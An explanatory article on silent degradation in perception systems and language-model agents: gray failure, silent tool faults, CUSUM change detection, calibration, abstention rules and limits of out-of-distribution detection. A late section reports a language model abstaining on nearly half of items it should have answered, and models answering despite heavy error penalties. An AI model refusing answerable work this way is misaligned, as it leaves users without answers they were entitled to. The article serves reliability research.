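# Silent degradation below fault thresholds in machine perception and AI agents

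## What silent degradation is

Silent degradation is a loss of accuracy or safety in an automated system that triggers no alarm. It can happen to any system that learned its behaviour from data and receives inputs of uneven quality, such as a car with a hazy camera, a factory controller with a drifting sensor, or a language model that answers questions from database replies. Such systems usually have a fault threshold, the value of a monitored signal at which the system declares a fault, warns somebody or stops. When the input is imperfect but the signal has not reached that threshold, the system keeps producing outputs in the usual form and at the usual rate, but more of them are wrong.

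An invented example puts numbers on this. A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and depends on one camera to find stopped vehicles ahead. Software gives the camera a health score between 0 and 1, with an alarm at 0.4. In clear air the score is 0.9 and the system detects a stopped vehicle at 120 m. Haze then brings the score down to 0.55 and the detection range down to 70 m. With one second of reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

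30 × 1 + 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 30 + 64 = 94 m

to stop. In clear air it had 26 m to spare. In the haze it is 24 m short and would hit the stopped vehicle at about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. The score stayed above 0.4 throughout, so no alarm sounded.

It is tempting to call the alarm badly set, but that depends on the speed. Suppose the detection range falls in a straight line with the score. The range then passes 94 m at a score of about 0.72, and this car needed its alarm there. At a score of 0.4 the range is about 49 m, which happens to be what a car at 20 m/s needs to stop. So 0.4 is a defensible setting at 72 km/h and a dangerous one at 108, with the same camera in the same haze. (Real crashes in glare, fog and dust have led US regulators to investigate Tesla's driver-assistance software.)

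### Input quality, monitor score and harm

The example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Input quality is how much information about the road the image still contains. The monitor's score is a number that software computes as a proxy for that quality. Harm is any damage that results when the car acts on the image, and it depends on factors outside the camera, such as speed and brakes.

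Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input is and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue that unusualness is an ambiguous target, because some unusual inputs do no damage and some ordinary ones produce errors. The best classifier they list for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, gets close to 91% of ordinary test images right. Its errors, roughly one image in eleven, involve nothing unusual that a detector could flag.

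Perception errors also differ in how much harm they cause. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as before, but one that misses a pedestrian can kill someone. Some machines can check for danger directly. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot with a laser sensor, where a simple rule compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle. A camera-based system can't do the same with raw pixels, because it needs the learned model to find a pedestrian before it can measure the distance, and that model is what needs checking. The correct answer is also usually unavailable while the system runs, so designers rely on proxy measures.

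### Gray failure

Engineers of large computer systems encountered this pattern before the builders of self-driving cars did, and they call it gray failure. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, credits the underlying idea, "differential observability", to a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues. The term means that an application and the failure detector observe the same component differently, so users experience problems while the detector reports the component as healthy.

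A year later, several of the same researchers described a clear case in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018). A cluster running ZooKeeper, software that coordinates the machines in a distributed system, nearly froze, and its clients could not write data. Yet the lead machine kept exchanging heartbeats with the others. Heartbeats are short periodic messages that mean "still running". They tested only whether the machines could reach one another, and writing data required more than that.

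A crash is much easier to deal with than silent degradation because heartbeats stop, requests time out and someone gets an alert. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call such failures loud and contrast them with silent ones in the services that connect applications to language models. In one silent failure, two routines serving the same conversation each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the first routine's turn. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, and response times and error rates looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were running a benchmark of how consistent a chatbot stays over a long conversation, and its scores dropped. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to estimate how common each kind is.

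The ZooKeeper detector monitored the wrong signal, but a detector can also miss a problem while monitoring the right one. Huang and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services outage that began with a memory leak. A monitor was tracking memory use, but it raised no alarm because of "the difficulty in setting accurate alarms for a dynamic system". As with the hazy camera, the signal was reasonable but the threshold was wrong for the conditions.

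They gathered evidence from the components that make requests of the failing one, since those components run into the errors first. Their detector, Panorama, caught all 15 gray failures that they reproduced, each in under seven seconds, while existing detectors caught only one, in 86 seconds. This approach works poorly for learned perception. A program waiting for a stuck server eventually gets a timeout, but a planning program gets no error when an obstacle is missing from its list, because the list is still valid input.

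### Tool results in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through tools such as a search engine, a database or a booking service. The model writes a request as text. Ordinary code around the model, known as the harness, turns that text into a call, sends it, and adds the reply to the model's input. The model has no other contact with the database, so right and wrong counts both reach it as a few digits. Failures that the software detects are reported separately. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Errors* page distinguishes a tool error, which arrives as a successful reply with an error flag for the model to read, from a protocol error, which never reaches the model. Both depend on some code detecting a problem. If none does, the reply comes back with a success code and no flag. The success code serves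 the same role as the camera's 0.55. It shows that a server handled the request, and the agent goes ahead as though the server had answered the question.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a commercial people-search service. The researchers searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With both filters in the format the vendor expects, the service returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none. With the size range written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884, exactly the number it returns with no size filter. Every reply had the status HTTP 200 and no error field. Li and colleagues consider the inflated count the more dangerous failure. This seems right, because a user is more likely to notice a zero than a count nearly six times too high.

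A silent tool fault is a reply marked as successful whose content is wrong, partial or an answer to some other question. It is harder to detect than haze, which visibly changes an image and so gives a monitor something to measure. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) point out in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* that the faulty replies they study are well formed and internally consistent, so the fault can't be found by inspecting the reply alone, only by making further queries to the same service.

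### Covariate shift, semantic shift and gradual drift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. It also lists causes such as blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a program that assumes Celsius but receives Fahrenheit. The definition fits mild haze better than thick fog, because once fog hides a truck completely, the correct label can no longer be determined from the pixels.

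Semantic shift occurs when a model receives kinds of object or case that it never learned to label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier that can label only dogs and cats and receives a picture of a fox. Neither label is right, however sharp the picture. A backup sensor or noise-removing software may help the classifier with a degraded image of a dog, but neither will help it with a fox. Papers use different terms, which makes their results easy to misread. Ferreira and colleagues call the fox's case "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known objects in unfamiliar states, such as an overturned truck.

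Gradual drift is a slow change in the data over time, with no single step large enough to stand out. For example, a temperature sensor's reading might creep up by 0.01 °C a day, while an alarm compares each day's reading with the previous day's and fires at a jump of 0.5 °C. After 200 days the sensor is off by 2 °C and the alarm has not fired. An alarm on the total deviation would fire eventually. The time or number of readings between the start of a degradation and the alarm is called the detection delay. Drift refers only to the pace of a change, so it covers both dust slowly building up on a lens and new types of vehicle gradually appearing on the roads.

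### False alarms, missed detections and AUROC

A false alarm is a flag on a normal input, and a missed detection is an abnormal input that passes without a flag. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose a detector that gives higher scores to more abnormal images scores three clear images at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two hazy ones at 0.3 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 raises no false alarms but misses one hazy image. A threshold of 0.25 catches both hazy images but also flags one clear image.

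To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). It equals the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random normal one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The five images above make six pairs of one hazy and one clear image. The hazy image scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

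The AUROC is the same whether the alarm threshold is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.99, even though at 0.99 the alarm would never fire on these images. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that a deployed system uses it. Some papers also report a more concrete figure, the share of abnormal inputs that a detector catches when its threshold lets 95% of normal ones through. Both figures depend on what the experimenter counted as abnormal. For example, a detector that is excellent at separating hazy images from clear ones can be poor at identifying the images that the model gets wrong.

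### Calibration and abstention

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and it would be convenient to use that as the monitor. This works only as far as the model has good calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers given with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

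ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m.

In another invented example, a model gives 100 answers in clear air: 60 with confidence 0.9, of which 54 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in both bins, so the ECE is zero. In haze the model states the same confidences, but only 42 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right. The gaps are now 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Accuracy has fallen from 78% to 62%, with no sign of the drop in the model's output. Calculating the ECE requires the correct answers, so it is reported in experiments but seldom shown on a dashboard. A low ECE also doesn't prove skill. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

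Abstention means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the model above abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8, it answers 60 of the 100 cases in both clear air and haze, for a coverage of 60%. Its selective risk is 10% in clear air and 30% in haze, but an operator who monitors only how often the system abstains would not notice the difference.

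Abstention works better when it is based on evidence from outside the model. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that checks tool results against extra queries and withholds those that fail. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, agents behind this harness answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of their answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% for agents with no guard. Per 100 tasks, that is about two wrong answers and 33 unanswered tasks. Only 25 of the 100 had a fault, so at least eight fault-free tasks also went unanswered, though even unguarded agents got only about 85% of fault-free tasks right. Whether the reduction in errors justifies the unanswered tasks depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

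## Theory: what a threshold can detect and when abstaining pays

Two old statistical results describe most of what a threshold can do. The first, from factory quality control, gives how long it takes to detect a change of a given size in noisy readings. The second, from pattern recognition, gives the confidence below which a system should abstain. Silent degradation tends to violate the assumptions behind both.

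### Overlapping distributions

Suppose a sensor reports the temperature of a tank once a minute. The tank's temperature is constant, and the readings scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The sensor then develops an offset and reads 0.5 °C too high on average. This moves the bell curve up by only one standard deviation, so it still overlaps heavily with the old one, and a reading 0.6 °C above the true temperature could easily come from either. We measure everything in standard deviations and write δ for the size of the shift, so here δ = 1.

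An alarm that uses one reading at a time has to cut through the overlap somewhere:

| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms from a healthy sensor | Share of the faulty sensor's readings above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 a day | 50% |
| 2 | 33 a day | 16% |
| 3 | 2 a day | 2.3% |
| 3.72 | 1 a week | 0.33% |

Lowering the threshold always includes more of both curves. A single reading has an AUROC of 0.76 at this shift and 0.53 at a shift of 0.1, which is barely better than guessing.

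Costs can settle where to cut. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to raise the alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and one reading in a thousand comes from a faulty sensor. The alarm should sound once the probability of a fault passes 1%, which by Bayes' theorem happens at 2.81 standard deviations. This threshold minimizes expected harm among single-reading thresholds, yet it misses more than 96% of the faulty readings, and only about one alarm in 70 is genuine.

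So some silent degradation occurs even when the alarm is set well, because healthy and faulty readings overlap. The operator can look for a better signal or combine several readings. Averaging 16 readings cuts the scatter to a quarter, which turns a shift of one standard deviation into a shift of four. But the operator has to choose the number of readings in advance, using enough to reveal a small fault but not so many that old healthy readings dilute a new one.

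### Deriving CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that in effect chooses its own window. It keeps a running sum of small excesses, hence the name CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the faulty curve explains a reading than the healthy curve does. For a reading x and two bell curves that are δ apart, the logarithm of this ratio is

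[x² − (x − δ)²] ÷ 2 = δ(x − δ/2).

The score is positive for readings above the midpoint between the two averages and negative for readings below it. While the sensor is healthy, x averages 0 and the score averages −δ²/2. After the shift, x averages δ and the score averages +δ²/2.

If the engineers knew when the fault began, they could add up the scores from that reading onwards. They don't, so they want the largest sum over all possible starting points. This takes less work than it might seem, since a sum that has gone negative can always be improved by starting again from zero. One stored number W is therefore enough:

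new W = max(0, old W + δ(x − δ/2)), with an alarm when W reaches b.

With δ = 1, each reading adds its excess over 0.5 to W. Readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 and 2.1 give W = 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 2.1 and 3.7. The highest reading, 2.1, is far below the single-reading threshold of 3.72, but W is climbing.

The threshold b limits how often false alarms occur. While the sensor is healthy, the likelihood ratio of a run of readings averages exactly 1, however long the run. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches e^b with probability at most e^−b. Each climb from zero therefore has at most that chance of causing a false alarm, so the mean time between false alarms is at least e^b readings. Setting b = ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 keeps false alarms to an average of at most one per 10,000 readings.

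After the shift the sum gains δ²/2 per reading on average, so it reaches b after about b ÷ (δ²/2) readings:

detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ (δ²/2).

For δ = 1 this is 9.21 ÷ 0.5, or about 18 readings. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), this is a worst case, in which W is at zero when the fault begins. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that he proved in 1971 that no method can improve on this delay to first order, meaning in the limit of very rare false alarms.

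### Checking the delays

The formula is only a first-order approximation, so it needs a check at one false alarm per 10,000 readings. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a more accurate one that David Siegmund published in 1985. It applies to a sum of x − K with an alarm at H, where K is usually δ/2:

average number of readings to an alarm = (e^(−2Δh) + 2Δh − 1) ÷ (2Δ²).

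Here Δ is the average of x − K, and h = H + 1.166, where the added constant allows for the sum overshooting its threshold. The formula gives the time between false alarms when Δ = −K and the delay when Δ = δ − K. For a single-reading threshold, the average delay is 1 divided by the chance that one faulty reading exceeds 3.72.

| Shift δ | Offset of the tank sensor | Single-reading threshold | CUSUM, first-order formula | CUSUM, Siegmund's formula |
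|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 °C | 306 readings | 18 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 °C | 3,800 | 295 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 °C | 6,800 | 1,840 | 605 |

The first-order figures are about right for the large shift but three times too pessimistic for the small one, because b = 9.21 is much stricter than necessary when δ is small. By Siegmund's formula, that threshold gives one false alarm per 2.2 million readings for δ = 0.1, and a threshold of about 3.9 would be enough for one per 10,000.

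At one reading a minute, CUSUM detects the 0.05 °C offset in about ten hours, while the single-reading alarm takes nearly five days. Reducing false alarms also adds less delay with CUSUM. At δ = 1, cutting them from one per 10,000 readings to one per million raises CUSUM's delay from 15 readings to 24, and the single-reading alarm's from 306 to about 11,500.

Small shifts still take many readings to detect by any method, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on how often readings arrive. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the shift is too small to see in a plot of the data, and CUSUM detects it after 60 readings. Collecting 60 readings takes two months at one per day, or one second at 60 per second.

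### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the engineers know the size of the shift, which they rarely do. If they set CUSUM for a shift of 1 and the real shift is 0.25, each reading adds −0.25 on average, so W keeps falling back to zero even after the fault has begun, and an alarm requires a chance run of high readings. By Siegmund's formula, the alarm takes about 520 readings, compared with 153 for a correctly set CUSUM. For a real shift of 0.1, it takes about 2,800. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) plots a similar case, in which a wrong assumption about the change makes the sum drift down after the change occurs.

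Setting a CUSUM for too small a shift delays detection much less. A CUSUM set for a shift of 0.1 needs about 42 readings to detect a shift of 1, compared with 15 at the ideal setting. Setting it for the smallest shift that matters therefore makes sense. Wang and Xie describe two alternatives. Engineers can run several CUSUMs in parallel, each set for a different shift, or use a generalized likelihood ratio test, which searches for the best-fitting shift at every step but usually needs more memory and computing time.

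CUSUM in this form also treats successive readings as independent, but successive camera frames are strongly dependent. Suppose software computes a health score 30 times a second, and a harmless shadow pushes it 0.7 standard deviations towards the faulty side for two seconds. With δ = 1, each of the 60 readings adds 0.2, for a total of 12, which is above the threshold of 9.21. The alarm sounds because CUSUM has counted one shadow as 60 independent pieces of evidence. Wang and Xie note that the delay formula can still hold when readings are dependent, but only if the likelihood ratios account for the dependence.

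Another solution is to set the threshold by simulation. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, did this for a model that describes satellite images. The test images were overlapping patches cut from larger scenes, so neighbours resembled each other. Mousist generated 2,000 sequences of clean images by drawing whole scenes at random and shuffling their patches, recorded the highest value that any of six CUSUMs reached in each sequence, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the sequences exceeded. Shuffling removes the original order of the patches, so a long spell of similar scenes in orbit could still push the false alarm rate above 5%.

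### Slow ramps and self-updating baselines

A drifting sensor doesn't jump to a new level and stay there. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the theory to changes that grow over time by replacing the constant gain per reading with a cumulative one. Let the offset grow by r standard deviations per reading. The i-th reading after the start then has a shift of ri and contributes (ri)²/2 on average, and the total after n readings is about r²n³/6. Setting this equal to 9.21 gives a rough delay for a detector that knows the shape of the ramp:

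n ≈ (55.3 ÷ r²)^(1/3).

For r = 0.001, this is about 380 readings, by which time the offset is 0.38 standard deviations. For a ramp ten times slower, it is about 1,770 readings, and the offset is only 0.18. A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the offset is smaller when the alarm fires, so slowness alone doesn't prevent a good detector from catching a drift. The single-reading alarm is much worse. At r = 0.001, it takes about 900 readings to have an even chance of firing, and the offset is then 0.9.

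The problem is much more serious when the monitor keeps updating its baseline, as many do because a fixed one would raise an alarm at every change of season. Suppose that the baseline moves 1% of the way towards each new reading, and the sensor drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per reading. The baseline soon trails the drift by a constant 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations. After 10,000 readings, or about a week, the tank sensor is wrong by ten standard deviations, which is 5 °C, but the monitor still measures a gap of 0.1. According to the table above, an alarm on single readings would now sound about once every 6,800 readings instead of once every 10,000, a change no operator would notice.

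*A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) describes the same weakness in detectors that estimate the distributions while they run. Data from the start of a slow change leak into the estimate of the pre-change distribution, which makes the change harder to see and can prevent detection altogether. *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) notes that when its self-adjusting chart raises no alarm for a long time, the process may be healthy, or it may have gone wrong early on and the chart adapted to it. A second baseline that never updates would help to tell these apart, but it would also cause more false alarms when conditions change for harmless reasons.

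Even a well-designed detector is useless if the system fails before the alarm. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added steadily growing errors to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and monitored a learned model's error in predicting each robot's next state. As the drift rate increased, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of rates. Runs ended 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the "undetectable" drifts might have been detected in longer runs. Longer runs would not have helped at one drift rate for Hopper, a one-legged robot, which fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none fired. Hopper was already fragile and fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift.

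### Chow's rule

Abstention concerns a single answer, so there is no need to wait for evidence to build up. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. If a correct answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of an error). The system should answer only if this is no more than the cost of abstaining:

(1 − p) × (cost of an error) ≤ cost of abstaining, or

p ≥ 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error).

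This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) treats his 1970 paper as part of the classical starting point for research on abstention. If the loss from abstaining is 5 and the loss from an error is 100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. If the loss from an error is 1,000, the threshold is 0.995. The right threshold for a car therefore rises with speed, because a collision does more damage, and falls when stopping is dangerous.

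The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the true probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But deep networks often get even the side wrong, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says the rule is hard to apply to these networks because the probabilities are difficult to estimate.

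Suppose that abstaining costs 5 and a wrong answer costs 100, and that a system reports a confidence of 0.96 for every answer, but in haze only 85% of its answers are correct. The reported confidence is always above the threshold of 0.95, so the system never abstains. At that confidence, the expected cost of answering is 100 × 0.04 = 4, which is less than 5. In haze, the true expected cost is 100 × 0.15 = 15, three times the cost of abstaining. Over 1,000 cases in haze, the system incurs a cost of 15,000 instead of the 4,000 implied by its reported confidence, while handing every case to a person would have cost 5,000.

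Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence with these losses. A system that reports 0.90 confidence when its true probability of being correct is 0.98 abstains at a loss of 5, when answering would have had an expected loss of 2. In the worst case, abstaining needlessly adds 5 to the loss, while answering when it should have abstained adds 95. An operator who doubts the calibration therefore has good reason to set the threshold higher than the rule suggests.

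If a model's confidence is too high in the same way everywhere, an operator can compensate by moving the threshold, given enough labelled cases to find the right place. This fails when the same confidence corresponds to different error rates in different conditions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measures the effect on a model whose decisions fall into several groups. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering everything gave an average penalty of 0.306 per item. Correcting the confidences within each group and then using one threshold lowered the average penalty by up to 0.028 per item compared with using one threshold on the original confidences. Keeping the original confidences and giving each group its own threshold lowered it just as much. The reduction was largest when the penalty for abstaining was 0.15 per item, nearly a fifth of the penalty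 for abstaining on everything. Clear air and haze are two such groups for a camera, but when degradation is silent, nobody knows that a new group has appeared.

Poor confidence estimates can also make the rule abstain too often to be useful. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied it to routing support tickets, with a cost of 1 for passing a ticket to a person and 5 for an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. In seven of the prompted language-model set-ups, the system passed every ticket to a person. Thresholds chosen on labelled data did reduce the cost for all four classifiers trained for the task.

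A more basic requirement is that accuracy rises with confidence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the score is the true log-odds of being correct, a stricter threshold never makes the remaining answers less reliable. Without that condition, a stricter threshold can make them less reliable. For example, if 40 of 50 answers with confidence 0.97 are right, and 45 of 50 with confidence 0.80 are right, a threshold of 0.95 discards the more accurate half and raises the selective risk from 15% to 20%.

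Language models may also fail to act on their own stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for an error. Answering then has a positive expected score only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 0.95 for a penalty of 19. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain. Models can also abstain when they should answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, abstained on 47% of items under a threshold of 10%, although it should have answered whenever its chance of being right was at least 10%. Ordinary code in the harness can apply Chow's rule consistently, but it still needs a trustworthy probability.

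### Why inputs alone can't reveal harm

A running system usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs but seldom has the correct answers, and in general even a clever monitor can't work out from those inputs alone whether accuracy has fallen.

Suppose a model uses images from a factory camera to sort metal parts into good and defective. It was trained only on silver parts and gets 98% of them right. A new supplier then sends parts with a dull grey surface, which make up 20% of the stream, and the model labels them all good. If the grey is a harmless coating and the parts are fine, accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 100% = 98.4%. If the grey is corrosion and the parts are all defective, accuracy is 78.4%. The images, labels and confidences are identical in both cases, so a monitor that receives nothing else must respond the same way in both. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false when the grey is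 a coating. If it stays silent, it misses a loss of almost 20 points when the grey is corrosion.

Randomness doesn't help. A monitor that raises an alarm with probability q has a false-alarm rate of q for the coating and a miss rate of 1 − q for the corrosion. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. More data doesn't help either, as the formula for the error rate makes clear:

error rate = sum over all inputs x of (how often x occurs) × (probability that the model's label for x is wrong).

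Unlabelled data can determine the first factor to any desired precision. The second depends on the correct labels, which are available only for the kinds of input that occurred in training. A monitor may well detect that grey parts are new, but it can't determine whether that matters.

Going further requires an assumption that connects the new inputs to known labels. Covariate shift, in which the correct label for each input stays the same, is not enough. It holds for both the coating and the corrosion, since the correct label of a grey part hasn't changed. Overlap is also needed, meaning that every kind of input in use also occurred in the labelled data. With both assumptions, the new accuracy is easy to estimate. Suppose a vision model is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and its test set was 90% daytime, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If half the images in use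 are now from the night, its accuracy should be 89%. This estimate requires a count of dark images but no new labels. It also assumes that the new night images resemble the old ones.

Another option is to assume that the model's confidence stays calibrated after the shift, so average confidence equals accuracy. That is a strong assumption for degraded inputs, and knowledge of the physics is often a better basis. If engineers have driven a test car through haze of measured density and recorded how many obstacles the camera missed, they can convert a haze reading into an expected miss rate, at least for that camera and type of haze.

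In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead use disagreement between models, and aim to raise an alarm only when a shift reduces accuracy. Their method samples many variants of the deployed classifier, all consistent with the training data, and raises an alarm if the variant that disagrees with it most does so unusually often. In the factory, some variants might well label grey parts defective, but they would do so whether the grey was coating or corrosion, so the alarm would sound in both cases. The guarantee therefore has to depend on an assumption that excludes one of them, and Nguyen and colleagues state that their proofs require assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

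Mousist's satellite monitor missed one loss of accuracy and switched off an estimate that had not become less accurate. It asked the same model about each image in six wordings, measured how far the answers disagreed, and fed the disagreement to CUSUM. When Mousist added artificial stripes to the images, the average error in the estimated ice and snow cover rose from 2.68 to 20.31 percentage points, and the monitor raised an alarm. The error for clouds rose from 12.82 to 14.99 points, but the monitor raised no alarm. In a separate test with blurred images, the monitor switched off five of the six estimates, one of which had not become less accurate. Disagreement is a reasonable clue, but a model can give the same wrong answer to all six wordings.

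When the harm is large, a few labelled cases are enough to detect it. In the factory, an inspector could find out by cutting open five grey parts. Small losses require many more labels. Distinguishing an error rate of 3% from one of 2% takes about 2,000 labelled cases if the one-point difference is to be about three times the sampling error. Sometimes the labels also come late. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues monitor predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so waiting for outcomes to check its predictions delays detection by up to two weeks before statistical testing can begin.

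## Experiments on out-of-distribution detectors

An OOD detector can only flag an input as unusual. How useful that flag is for partly degraded inputs depends on what the detector measures.

### How a detector scores an input

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into a long list of numbers called features. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

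pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Many detectors take their score from either the logits or the features. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of these probabilities:

MSP = max over k of pₖ.

If the logits for cat, truck and airplane are 4, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.94. If they are 1.5, 1 and 0, it is 0.55, and a detector that flags anything below 0.7 would flag the image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this simple score is still competitive with much more elaborate ones.

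The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. From the training images, the detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with feature vector f,

distance = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

and the detector flags the image if the distance is large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by the normal amount of variation in its direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 3 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 3² ÷ 1² = 9, while an image 10 units from the average on the second has a distance of only 10² ÷ 10² = 1. A large change therefore counts for little if ordinary images already vary a lot in that direction.

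### What a detector can learn from normal data

Designers can't collect examples of everything that might go wrong, so many detectors learn from normal inputs only. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. They call a detection problem learnable if some method's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the training set grows. The method must do this for every kind of abnormal input the problem allows, however common those inputs are.

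As with the tank sensor, overlap between normal and abnormal inputs rules out perfect detection, and it usually rules out learnability too. Suppose a healthy camera produces clear images 80% of the time and slightly hazy ones 20% of the time. A camera with a fogged lens produces slightly hazy images half the time and very hazy ones the other half. Let α be the share of images that come from the fogged lens. Flagging slight haze gives an error rate of 0.2(1 − α), and accepting it gives 0.5α. Neither is zero, and accepting slight haze is better only if α is below 2/7, or about 29%. Images from the healthy camera contain no information about α or fogged lenses, so a detector trained only on them can't determine which choice is better, however many images it has.

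Fang and colleagues' proof generalizes this. The error rate of any fixed rule is a straight line in α, but the lowest possible error rate in the example rises and then falls, with a bend at 2/7, and no straight line can follow it. Learnability therefore requires that

lowest error at α = (1 − α) × (lowest error on normal inputs) + α × (lowest error on abnormal inputs).

In the example, a detector that accepts every image makes no errors on normal images, and one that flags every image makes none on abnormal images, so the right-hand side is zero but the left-hand side is not. *On the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 extension of this work, proves a similar impossibility result for AUROC, so evaluating detectors without fixing a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

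Even when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which the normal inputs are all the numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and every abnormal input equals the missing number. No learning method can determine the missing number from a finite sample of normal inputs. If half of all inputs are abnormal, every learning method has an expected error of at least 25% on some problem without overlap.

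Garov and Chaudhuri also list conditions that make detection learnable:

| Condition | What the detector can accept as normal | Is there a training set size that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of known width separates normal from abnormal inputs | Everything within that distance of a training example | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either normal or abnormal inputs changes smoothly | Small neighbourhoods of training examples, or regions where they are dense | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
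| No overlap, and normal inputs have a continuous density over a region without dents or holes | Everything that lies between training examples | No |

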